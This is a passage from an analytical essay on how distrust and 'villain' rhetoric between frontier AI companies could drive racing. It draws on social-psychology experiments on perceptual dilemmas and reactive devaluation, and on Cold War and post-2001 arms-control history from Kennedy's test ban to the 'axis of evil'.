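A developer's beliefs about how its rival sees it, called meta-perceptions, can also lead it to race, even if neither side thinks the other is greedy. Suppose a developer knows that its rival would prefer mutual restraint, but believes that the rival sees it as a villain. The developer will then expect the rival to race out of fear, so it will race too. Praising the rival would not change that belief. The developer would need to learn that the rival thinks better of it than it had assumed.

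Plous's evidence about preferences is weaker than his reasoning. A senator asked about disarmament has good reason to say he favours it, and stand-ins can't tell us what the Soviet leadership privately wanted. If one side did want an advantage, its opponent's suspicion was correct.

In a later experiment, Plous (1987) had some people play a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. People in both games kept competing against an opponent that matched their moves. When the opponent cooperated unconditionally at first and then began matching, people cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. That makes sense, because an unprompted concession can correct a false belief about what the other side wants, but it can't remove a real temptation to take advantage.

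Even non-binding talk may help if the suspicion is mistaken. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) cites a model by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which such talk can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. This result holds only if very few states would arm whatever the other did.

### How an image of bad faith survives concessions

Some people's image of an opponent hardly changes when the opponent makes a concession. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) studied how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, viewed the Soviet Union. Dulles tended to attribute friendlier Soviet behaviour to weakness or a wish to deceive, so it did little to improve his view of Soviet intentions. This pattern is called the inherent bad faith model. Holsti quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding's description of how people see nations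 at odds: "the enemy is all bad, one's own nation is of spotless virtue".

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a rival is trustworthy. The rival then makes a concession, which the observer thinks a trustworthy rival would make with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.2. The new belief is

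(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Now suppose that a second observer starts from the same 0.3 but thinks that a hostile rival would make the concession with probability 0.7, either because it is weak or because it wants to lull its opponents. The new belief is

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.73 ≈ 0.33.

If further concessions are independent evidence of the same strength, a second one raises the first observer's estimate to 0.87, well above the two-thirds required in the assurance game. The second observer needs twelve concessions to get that far, and few rivals would make that many while getting almost no credit for each one.

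The second observer may be reasonable, since a cynical company might have revised the Pentagon contract under public pressure as readily as a sincere one. A concession is good evidence of sincerity only if a hostile rival would have been unlikely to make it. The source of the 0.7 is important. It may be based on experience with similar rivals, or the observer may have chosen it after the concession to protect an existing opinion.

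There is one check on this. If a concession raises the second observer's belief to 0.33, then a refusal has to lower it, in this case to about 0.22. Someone who thinks less of a rival when it refuses and also when it gives way has made a mistake whatever the rival is really like, because both of two opposite results can't count against it. (Rating a particular proposal lower because an adversary made it, known as reactive devaluation, is a separate tendency.)

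Stalin died in March 1953, but according to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, President Eisenhower and Dulles did not alter their perceptions of the Soviet Union until 1956. Three years would be a long delay for AI developers, who can release several generations of models in that time. The political scientist James Richter writes that the American and Soviet governments each believed that accommodation would encourage the other to demand more, and that this belief hampered their negotiations.

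### From voters to chief executives

Most of the people in the psychological studies were judging millions of strangers, whereas Altman and Amodei are each judging a former colleague. Lees and Cikara cite other research in which people expected more hostile behavior from groups than from individuals, so the bias may be weaker when one executive judges another. Guvensoy (2025) also found that positive contact was associated with more accurate beliefs about the other group's attitudes in three ethnic and religious conflicts.

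Knowing someone well doesn't always lead to trust. Amodei knows both Hassabis and Altman well but trusts only Hassabis. His distrust of Altman grew out of their dealings at OpenAI, whereas voters who think badly of the other party have rarely dealt with its leaders. Studies of voters therefore give little reason to dismiss Amodei's opinion as bias.

People still have to interpret private evidence, and Amodei and OpenAI's managers did so much as the partisans did, suspecting each other's motives while attributing their own conduct to principle. People who have known each other for a long time have more incidents to remember, but they may remember the ones that suit their view. In the surveys, researchers could compare people's guesses about the other side with what that side reported, but nobody has a comparable record of what Altman intended in his dealings with Amodei.

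Commercial rivalry also involves different motives. Israelis could plausibly explain rocket fire by hate, but few people think OpenAI releases products because it hates Anthropic. With companies, the question is more often whether they act from mission or greed, or from caution or a desire for control. People probably judge rivals' motives more harshly than their own here too, but none of these studies measured that.

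Senior officials seem to make such mistakes too. Dulles had diplomats and intelligence reports to consult and strong reasons to judge the Soviet Union correctly. But he was judging a distant government that his country had limited contact with, so his case is closer to American and Chinese views of each other than to the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese commentators reasoned much as he did when they took an American request for safety talks as a sign of weakness.

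The studies probably apply best to the companies' employees, many of whom, like voters, know a rival's leaders only from a distance. Companies need their employees' help to run joint tests or carry out an agreement. An anonymous survey could test whether these employees are in a perceptual dilemma by asking staff at each frontier developer whether they would support slower development if rivals also slowed down, and what share of their rivals' staff they think would agree. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition partly answers the first question, but it doesn't record how many people declined to sign or what the signatories expect from other companies.

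If the guesses were too low, publishing the true figures would be an easy way to raise trust. But if the guesses were right or too generous, the same survey would give each company a better reason to race.

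## Why offers from a distrusted rival are marked down

People tend to value a proposed agreement less if an adversary wrote it, even when the terms are the same. This tendency, called reactive devaluation, can apply to a treaty or to a standard for testing AI models.

### One arms plan, three authors

In 1986 Constance Stillinger and other psychologists asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in both American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They told some people that President Ronald Reagan had proposed it, some that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had, and some that it came from a group of unnamed policy analysts. These were the shares who thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both countries evenly:

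| Supposed author | Favourable or even-handed |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Compared with the analysts' version, which carried neither leader's name, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so distrust of the adversary had a larger effect than loyalty to the president. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, treated results like this as a reason talks can fail even when the terms would suit both sides. But few pedestrians could have worked out how the cuts would affect the balance of power, so the author's name was one of the few clues they had. Reagan and Gorbachev, who had experts to advise them, signed an arms treaty the following year.

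In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found the same tendency among people living through the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by Israel less favourably when they thought it was Palestinian than when they thought it was their own government's. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs also each rated a Palestinian plan lower when told that the other side had written it.

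Distrust of one's own leaders can have a similar effect. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians, while Jewish doves did not. A chief executive who negotiates with a rival could get the same reaction from employees who think the company is already too soft.

A friendly reply can also make people think less of their own side's proposal. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews thought better of a concession Israel had offered when a news report said the Palestinians had rejected it than when it said they had accepted it. So if a rival welcomes a company's draft, the company's own staff may start to wonder whether it conceded too much.

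This reasoning is sometimes sound. An adversary knows its own interests and will choose terms that serve them. If the two sides want opposite things, someone who can't judge a proposal's value can sensibly treat the adversary's support as a bad sign. But the two sides' interests are often not completely opposed. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* compared 256 possible peace deals using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the existing situation. The most popular included practical benefits such as freedom of movement for everyone and unrestricted access to holy sites. If a deal is one of those 55, the other side's approval is no reason to think it harmful.

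People may value a concession less once it is available, even if they aren't hostile to whoever offers it. During the campaign against apartheid, researchers asked Stanford students to rate plans for the university to sell investments linked to South Africa. The students rated the university's plan higher while it was hypothetical than after the university announced it, and although they were in a dispute with the university, it was hardly an enemy. If availability alone makes an offer less appealing, politer language between AI companies would remove only part of the discount.

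### What moral language adds

Moral language can make an agreement harder to reach by making a trade seem like a betrayal. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) studied this among Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Participants read hypothetical peace deals that required their side to give up something many of them considered sacred, meaning they would not trade it, whatever the benefit. For settlers this was land, and for refugees it was the right to return to their former homes.

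Some participants read a version of the deal with an added material benefit, such as a large sum of money for their side. Among those who considered the issue sacred, this increased anger and support for violent opposition, although ordinary bargaining theory predicts that it should make the deal more attractive, or at least no worse. Others read a version in which the adversary also gave up something sacred to it. That reduced the opposition, even though it brought them no material gain.

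Offering to pay people to give up something they hold sacred can insult them because it implies that the thing has a price. *What Sustains Wars*, which draws on behavioural and brain studies of committed fighters, argues that attempts to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire and that business-like negotiations with them would probably fail. Few disputes between AI companies are like that. Musk was willing to do business with Anthropic even after calling it "evil". The research on sacred values is more relevant to commitments that a company says it will not trade for anything, such as a refusal to help with mass surveillance.

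Moral conviction is a milder and more common obstacle. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2005) found that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed. In groups with mixed views, they cooperated less and had more trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling the disagreement. Timothy Ryan (2017) found that Americans who saw a political issue in moral terms were more opposed to compromise, more inclined to punish politicians who compromised and more willing to give up material gains. This was true of economic issues as well as social ones, so a dispute over how long to test a model could become a moral one too.

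These findings mostly concern convictions people already held, so they don't show that calling a rival wicked creates such convictions in listeners. Valerio Capraro and David Rand came closer to testing the effect of words in an experiment described in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024). People chose between dividing money equally and a less equal option that produced more in total. They leaned towards the equal division when the labels were "more fair" and "less fair", and towards the larger total when the labels for the same two options were "less generous" and "more generous". So moral words can change a choice when the payoffs stay the same, but the direction depends on the words.

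### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

In the best-known experiment on the wording of a game, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had 48 American students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Some played it as the "Community Game" and others as the "Wall Street Game", under the same rules. About two-thirds of choices were cooperative under the first name and about one-third under the second. People who knew the players failed to predict who would cooperate, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, gave similar results.

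Later experiments found smaller effects or none. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists eleven experiments on such labels. The table shows the five that compared "Community" with a financial name and reported the size of the difference. The later four are by Ellingsen and colleagues, Columbus and colleagues, Brandts and Schwieren, and De Haan and Van Veldhuizen.

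| Experiment | Participants | Extra cooperation under "Community" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues (2004) | 48 | +34.6 |
| Brandts and Schwieren (2009) | 93 | −0.5 |
| Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) | 448 | +18.5 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) | 52 | −8.9 |
| Columbus and colleagues (2020) | 204 | +10.7 |

The largest effect comes from the smallest experiment, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect in general. Names also seem to matter less when more people play. Brandts and Schwieren used groups of four and measured the share of their money that people contributed to a common fund. Experiments that compared a friendly name with a neutral description found no statistically significant difference.

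The 2023 paper also reports a new experiment, in which 188 people in Zurich contributed to a common fund in groups of four. Over ten rounds, they gave more when the game was called "Community" than when it was called "Wall Street", but the name made no clear difference when they made only one decision. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) instead found higher contributions under "Wall Street".

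A related finding also failed a close replication. In 2003 Aaron Kay and Lee Ross had 56 people work through words about either cooperation or competition before considering a prisoner's dilemma. Those given the cooperative words said they were more willing to cooperate. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, repeated the study with 346 Argentine students and found no such effect. Students expected 51% of others to cooperate after the cooperative words and 53% after the competitive ones. This does not refute the experiments on names, since players can learn something about a game from its name but not from a few scattered words. But it is a reason not to trust a small study just because its result sounds obvious.

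When names do have an effect, they probably work by changing what players expect of each other. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* notes that Liberman and colleagues' labels seemed to affect players' beliefs about whether the other person would cooperate. Ellingsen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing who could act and when. The effect disappeared when only one player controlled her own choice, and also when the players moved in turn. If "Community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too. The reversed result in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* also disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs.

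In the assurance game, a name of this kind would change what a developer expects its rival to do, but not the payoffs. It should therefore matter most when developers have to act without seeing what their rivals are doing. But the names in these experiments described the game, and nobody told the players that their opponent was reckless or dishonest. Applying the results to villain framing means assuming that describing a rival this way would have a similar effect.

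### Why groups compete more than individuals

Companies usually make decisions in groups, and groups tend to be more competitive than individuals. Tim Wildschut, Chester Insko and colleagues (2003) found this tendency in a review of 130 comparisons between groups playing against each other and individuals doing the same, in games where each side could gain by taking advantage of the other.

Wildschut and Insko attribute the difference to fear and greed. Members of a group expect another group to take advantage of them, and they can hear colleagues voice the same fear. They also encourage one another to take the larger gain, and no one person has to take the blame. In the assurance game, the fear is of getting 0 by holding back alone, and the greed is for what a developer could get by racing while the other holds back.

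The difference between groups and individuals was larger when the two sides' interests conflicted severely and when the members of each group had to decide together. It was smaller when the opponent copied the other side's moves than when the opponent always cooperated. The fear can arise without villain framing, though such framing could add to it. Even if two chief executives trust each other, their companies might not.

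Groups may be less hostile than these results suggest, because the games gave them few ways to help themselves without hurting anyone. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) added such an option to a game in which players in two groups of three received tokens. A player could keep a token and get 2 units of money, or give it to one of two funds. The first fund paid 1 unit to every member of the player's own group. The second fund paid the same but also took 1 unit from every member of the other group.

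People who gave tokens away gave almost all of them to the harmless fund. When members could talk within their group beforehand, they gave more to help their group but did no more to harm the other one. In a comparison game that offered only the harmful fund, people still contributed to it. An outsider watching that game might have concluded that they hated the other group, but many of them probably wanted only to help their own.

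Weisel and Böhm's results limit how far this applies, since hatred did play a part in moral conflicts between strong enemies. Villain framing could push companies towards that kind of conflict. An AI race may also leave companies less room than Halevy's game did to help themselves without harming others. A company that improves its own position usually worsens its rival's, even if it wishes the rival no harm.

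### A standard drafted by one company

Suppose a frontier developer drafts a standard that gives outside testers 30 days with every new model before release, and asks its rivals to sign it. (Amodei has made real proposals to the industry, but the causes of a refusal are easier to separate in an invented case.) One rival expects to gain 2 units from signing if the standard is fair, because there would be fewer accidents and less pressure to rush. It expects to lose 3 if some clause quietly favours the drafter.

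If a neutral standards body had written the text, the rival would put the chance of such a clause at 20%. Signing would then be worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. Because a competitor wrote it, the rival puts the chance at 50%, and signing is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. So the rival refuses a text it would have accepted from the standards body.

The refusal may be reasonable. The drafter might already test its models for 30 days, so the rule would delay only its competitors. But the rival's engineers can look for such advantages clause by clause. If they find none and lower their estimate to 20%, signing is worth 1 again, and refusing only because of who wrote the rule would be a bias.

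It is an inference that engineers would behave like the pedestrians surveyed in 1986 or the Israelis in Maoz and colleagues' studies. Engineers can check more of the text, which should make the author's name less important. But they can also find more wording to be suspicious of, such as the definition of a "new model".

Villain framing could raise the 50% estimate further. If the drafter has publicly said that its rival doesn't care whom it hurts, the rival may suspect that the standard is meant to embarrass it or slow it down. This is also an inference, because the experiments on reactive devaluation varied a proposal's author but not the author's earlier statements.

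Suppose the drafter offers free use of its testing tools, worth 1 to the rival whether or not the standard is fair. Signing is then worth 0.5, so a rival that sees the standard as a business matter should accept. But if the drafter has presented signing as a test of decency, some of the rival's staff may feel that the company is taking a bribe to admit past wrongdoing. Ginges and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, though extending them from sacred land to software testing is the most speculative step in the case. By the same analogy, the drafter might do better to give up something it has treated as a matter of principle, such as its insistence on choosing the testers.

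The standard's name probably matters less. Companies might expect more compliance with a "shared safety commitment" than with "competitor release rules", but the mixed results of the Community Game suggest the effect is small at best. If the testers published the date they received each model, companies could see who was complying and would rely less on guessing from the name.

Research on groups suggests that a committee at the rival company would be more suspicious than the chief executive alone. Halevy and colleagues' results suggest that the committee might still accept a clause that protects its own company without harming the drafter, such as one that keeps test results from competitors. Both predictions are inferences from small groups, mostly of students, to organisations with lawyers and shareholders.

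A rival that could not afford the delay would refuse the standard whoever wrote it, even the standards body. If 30 days without a new model would cost the rival 4 in lost sales, even a standard it knew to be fair would leave it 2 worse off. The drafter could change its mind only by shortening the delay or making up the loss.

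## What arms control shows about hostile rhetoric

Governments have negotiated over weapons with enemies they publicly called evil, so the history of arms control offers a test with real stakes. Four cases between 1963 and 2002 allow a comparison between what American presidents said and what then happened to the talks:

| Speech | Matter under discussion | What followed | Other possible causes |
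|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, June 1963: calls for a new attitude to the Soviet Union | A ban on nuclear tests | A partial ban in August 1963 | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Reagan, March 1983: "evil empire" | Medium-range missiles in Europe | A Soviet walkout in 1983, a treaty in 1987 | New American missiles, then a new Soviet leader |
| Bush, January 2002: "axis of evil" (Iran) | Cooperation over Afghanistan | Contacts until May 2003, then a break | Arms shipments, al-Qaeda, nuclear sites |
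| Bush, January 2002: "axis of evil" (North Korea) | A 1994 deal freezing plutonium production | Collapse of the deal within a year | A secret uranium programme |

### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

In a graduation speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and said that both countries had a deep interest in halting the arms race. On 25 July, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The next day, Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, that the speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's records. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

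Khrushchev had reason to be generous, because he had just got a treaty and hoped for more. Still, few records show so directly that a leader noticed and valued a change in his adversary's language.

But Kennedy changed more than his language. In the same speech, he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. This was the kind of small one-sided concession that Charles Osgood's strategy of graduated reciprocation recommends, and nobody knows how Khrushchev would have received the warm words without it. Kennedy also announced that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* notes that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed on them, so the speech cannot have caused the talks.

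The speech also did not soften Khrushchev's position on inspection, the hardest question. Five weeks later he told Harriman that he would allow no inspections and withdrew an earlier offer of two or three, according to another State Department *Editorial Note*. Harriman and his British colleague saw no use in arguing and proposed a ban limited to the three environments where it would need no inspectors. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers continued them.

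The main rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Salem Press, a reference publisher, writes that both leaders saw the need for a treaty after the crisis. Khrushchev also had other motives. He opened the July talks by speaking of the burden of military spending, according to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, and he was quarrelling with China, whose delegates were in Moscow that month. But the crisis alone had not produced a treaty by June, because the two sides still disagreed on the number of inspections. The speech may have made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a limited deal he already had reasons to want, which is a smaller effect than turning an enemy into a partner.

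### The "evil empire" and the missile talks

President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" on 8 March 1983, in a speech urging American evangelicals to oppose a freeze on nuclear weapons. In a part of the speech that is quoted far less often, he said that Americans should not refuse to seek an understanding with the Soviet leaders, and he repeated proposals to halve strategic ballistic missiles and abolish land-based medium-range ones.

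The Geneva talks on medium-range missiles, which began in late 1981, were in trouble months before Reagan spoke of an evil empire. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, which could reach any European capital, and NATO planned to answer with American Pershing II and cruise missiles from late 1983. In the summer of 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, tried out a compromise on his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, during a walk outside the city. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, is named after this episode. Both governments rejected the compromise.

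Private diplomacy continued after the speech. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, disliked the speech, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*. A White House *Memorandum of Conversation* from June 1983 records that Shultz had met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about ten times since February. Also in June, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told Harriman that war might not come about through evil but could through miscalculation.

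Relations became much worse after 1 September, when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. On 28 September Andropov accused American leaders of "foul-mouthed abuse mingled with hypocritical sermons" and said that recent events had dispelled any illusions about the administration. A West European diplomat thought that Reagan's attacks on the morality of the Soviet system had been "the last straw", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, American diplomats in Moscow judged that Andropov's resentment was probably real but pointed out that he had not rejected the details of Reagan's latest missile proposals. Andropov himself had said that Soviet policy was not built on emotions.

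The Soviet delegation left the Geneva talks in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived. Two months later the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said the missiles had "blasted away" the talks (The Press, *Talks 'blasted away' by missiles*, 1984). In a statement that the United Nations circulated in 1983, the Soviet government blamed American proposals that it said would tilt the balance of forces. The government had a strong motive to blame the missiles, because it wanted to divide NATO over them, but the timing supports Gromyko. Soviet negotiators kept talking for more than eight months after Reagan's "evil empire" speech and left when the missiles came.

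Dobrynin is the best witness for an effect of rhetoric. He wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" and produced the opposite of what Washington intended. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, quote him to explain why the Soviet side prepared for a long confrontation instead of making new proposals. But belligerence includes weapons as well as words, and Dobrynin does not separate the two. Andropov's complaint about Reagan's "vulgar speeches" is also popular evidence, but the timing is a problem. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, sets the complaint beside the "evil empire" speech, but the conversation he cites for it took place in July 1981, twenty months before that speech.

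### How frightened the Soviet leaders were

In an exercise called Able Archer 83, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO officers rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain, later claimed that the KGB feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. If he was right, that year's hostility nearly led to nuclear war.

Miles rejects this account, using archives from several former Warsaw Pact members. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Politburo's first meeting afterwards dealt only with domestic matters. Some Soviet forces did go on alert, but they stood down on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear stage, when frightened commanders would have wanted them ready.

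The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, makes the opposing case. It republished records that the State Department had removed from its official history, including a report by Leonard Perroots, an American general. He wrote that the alert of one Soviet air army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In February 1990 a presidential advisory board reported that it had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. The Soviet General Staff's own journal had published a complaint in February 1984 that it had become difficult to tell NATO's exercises from preparations for an attack.

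The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, since air force commanders in Germany may have been alarmed while the Politburo was not. The General Staff's archives, which might settle the matter, remain closed. The dispute matters less to the question of rhetoric than its fame suggests, because those who believe in the scare attribute it to the Pershing missiles, the scale of the exercises and NATO's new message formats. None of their main evidence shows a Soviet officer expecting an attack because of Reagan's language. The Soviet government also caused some of the fear itself, since its campaign against the missiles included warnings that they might lead to war, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Able Archer observes.

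The war scare may have mattered most for its effect on Reagan. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's work in *Article Review 1024*, argues that Reagan's belief that the Soviets feared an attack helped turn him towards a steadier relationship with them, even if the war scare was a myth. Reagan had corrected his idea of how the Soviets saw him. But his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered him as more dismissive, thinking the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid.

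### Softer words, and a treaty four years later

Reagan's aides began drafting a milder speech that same November, and he gave it on 16 January 1984. In his *Address to the Nation and Other Countries on United States-Soviet Relations* (1984) he called for "genuine cooperation" and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American one. He did not take back what he had said before, but he argued that the two governments' dislike of each other's systems was "no reason to refuse to talk".

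The German foreign minister reportedly danced for joy when he read Reagan's address. The Soviet news agency dismissed it as "loquacious rhetoric" covering an unchanged position, according to a State Department *Editorial Note* on the address. The dismissal was partly fair, since Reagan offered no new concession and the missiles were still arriving. Kennedy, by contrast, had announced a pause in nuclear testing, and talks with Khrushchev's negotiators were already expected, so the Soviet government had more than his tone to respond to. Reagan also accused the Soviet Union of breaking existing agreements, and its secret biological weapons programme later proved to be a more serious breach than his charge suggested.

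Shultz and Gromyko needed another year to agree on new talks, which opened in March 1985 (the State Department's *Preface* to its records of the period). Mikhail Gorbachev came to power that month. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles on terms close to those Reagan had proposed in 1981. Reagan said in Red Square the following May that "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era" (the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*).

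Savranskaya and Blanton trace the treaty to causes that had little to do with Reagan's rhetoric. Soviet military planners had concluded by the mid-1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe, though Communist doctrine kept them from saying so openly. Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the economy. He also came to trust Reagan after meeting him at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, and by early 1987 he was much less afraid of Reagan's planned missile shield. He then made large concessions, including giving up 239 SS-23 missiles whose tested range was below the treaty's limit, over the objections of his generals.

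Less than five years after calling the Soviet Union evil, Reagan signed one of the most far-reaching arms treaties of the Cold War with it. Soviet rhetoric had been at least as harsh. *Moscow's Hot War of Words* (Heritage Foundation, 1984) called verbal outrage standard procedure for Soviet officials. Reagan's admirers can argue that Gorbachev conceded because the United States had been so tough. On that account, the missiles and the military budget deserve at least as much credit as the speeches. The same toughness had also produced only deadlock under Andropov.

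### Iran after the "axis of evil"

On 29 January 2002 President George W. Bush said that Iran, Iraq and North Korea, with their terrorist allies, formed an "axis of evil". In the previous months, Iran had helped the United States in Afghanistan. The two governments had no embassies in each other's capitals, but their diplomats met quietly in Europe. The Bonn conference chose a new Afghan government in December 2001. According to James Dobbins, who led the American delegation there, the Iranian envoy Javad Zarif persuaded a stubborn Afghan faction to accept fewer ministries.

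Ryan Crocker, an American diplomat who took part in the secret meetings, blamed the speech for ruining them. He told the New Yorker in 2013 that his Iranian counterpart had complained of being personally damaged by it, and said, "One word in one speech changed history." His account is the clearest testimony in any of the four cases that villain framing harmed cooperation. The mechanism is plausible, since Iranian officials who favoured working with the Americans had taken a risk at home and Bush's words made them look foolish.

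Dobbins recalls that in March 2002, some weeks after the "axis of evil" speech, Iranian officials in Geneva offered to help train up to 20,000 soldiers for the new Afghan army under American leadership. He took the offer to Washington, where nobody was interested. Contacts continued until May 2003, when the Bush administration broke them off after bombings in Saudi Arabia that it linked to al-Qaeda members in Iran. The Iranians would hardly have made that offer if the speech had simply driven them away. The speech may have had a worse effect on the Americans, who would have had to explain why they were training an army with a member of the axis of evil. Or perhaps it had no separate effect, and the people who wrote the phrase already wanted no partnership with Iran.

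There were also grounds for hostility. In early January 2002 Israel had seized a ship carrying about 50 tonnes of weapons, which Israeli and American officials traced to Iran. That August an exile group revealed a hidden uranium enrichment site at Natanz. Crocker and Dobbins could know what Iranian diplomats told them, but neither could see inside the Iranian government. Historians still have no Iranian archives to check the two men's accounts against.

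### North Korea and the uranium dispute

President Bush's 2002 "axis of evil" speech also named North Korea, which had a formal agreement with the United States to lose. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two nuclear reactors less suited to making weapons. By the time of the speech, the reactors were years behind schedule and the Bush administration had put off further engagement.

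The agreement lasted about nine months after the speech. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002. In October James Kelly, an American envoy, went to Pyongyang and confronted officials with intelligence that they were secretly trying to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The Americans left believing that the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

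North Korea's foreign ministry cited the "axis of evil" in a statement on 25 October, calling the phrase a declaration of war and a breach of the American promise not to threaten the North with nuclear weapons. The phrase was a convenient excuse for a government that had just been caught cheating, but the fear may have been real, since Bush was then preparing to invade Iraq, another of the three countries he had named.

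North Korea had obtained centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network before Bush's speech, so the speech cannot have caused the cheating. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. But the programme's size in 2002 is much less certain, and American officials lowered their confidence about it in 2007. Another administration might have used the evidence to bargain for an end to the uranium work while keeping the plutonium frozen. The deal's collapse freed North Korea to resume plutonium production, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Villain framing may have made bargaining harder to defend in Washington, though other factors certainly did too.

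Bush later negotiated with North Korea anyway. In 2007 his administration agreed to supply fuel again if North Korea disabled its plutonium plant, and in 2008 it removed the country from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. That deal failed too, in a dispute over verification.

### Why hawks sometimes make peace more easily

Reagan and Bush later dealt with governments they had condemned, and according to an old saying, only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea with survey experiments on the American public and found that hawks face less opposition at home when they seek reconciliation. In one version, people read about a president who made a peaceful gesture towards China. Compared with keeping the status quo, the gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if the president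 was a dove and by 12 if he was a hawk, according to their summary on Good Authority, a political science website. People assume that a hawk must have seen a good reason for the gesture, whereas a dove would have made it anyway.

Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev seems to have understood that Reagan's reputation for toughness could help get a treaty approved. In February 1987 he urged Gorbachev to sign a separate treaty on medium-range missiles quickly, because the Republican right was strong and Reagan would soon leave office. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Jimmy Carter had no such reputation, and the Senate never voted on the arms treaty he signed in 1979, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would have hurt any president's chances.

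Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that when hawks make conciliatory gestures, their reputation may hurt them with the adversary enough to offset the advantage it gives them at home. The Soviet reaction to Reagan's 1984 speech looks like an example. Hostile words also strengthen the other side's hawks, a problem the Iranian diplomats whom Crocker met would have recognised. Gottfried and Trager, in *A Preference for War*, used a survey experiment on presidential approval and found that aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader raised the approval a president could expect from war and lowered the value of a compromise.

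The experiments on hawks varied a leader's policy reputation, not whether the leader had called anyone evil. A president can earn a reputation for toughness by buying missiles or listing the other side's violations, so the hawk's advantage is no argument for insults. By analogy, Amodei could probably persuade Anthropic's most suspicious employees to accept a safety agreement with OpenAI more easily than a colleague who had always liked Altman could. His detailed objections to OpenAI's Pentagon contract would help him persuade them as much as the word "mendacious" would, and would give OpenAI's staff less to resent.

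### Agreements that never happened

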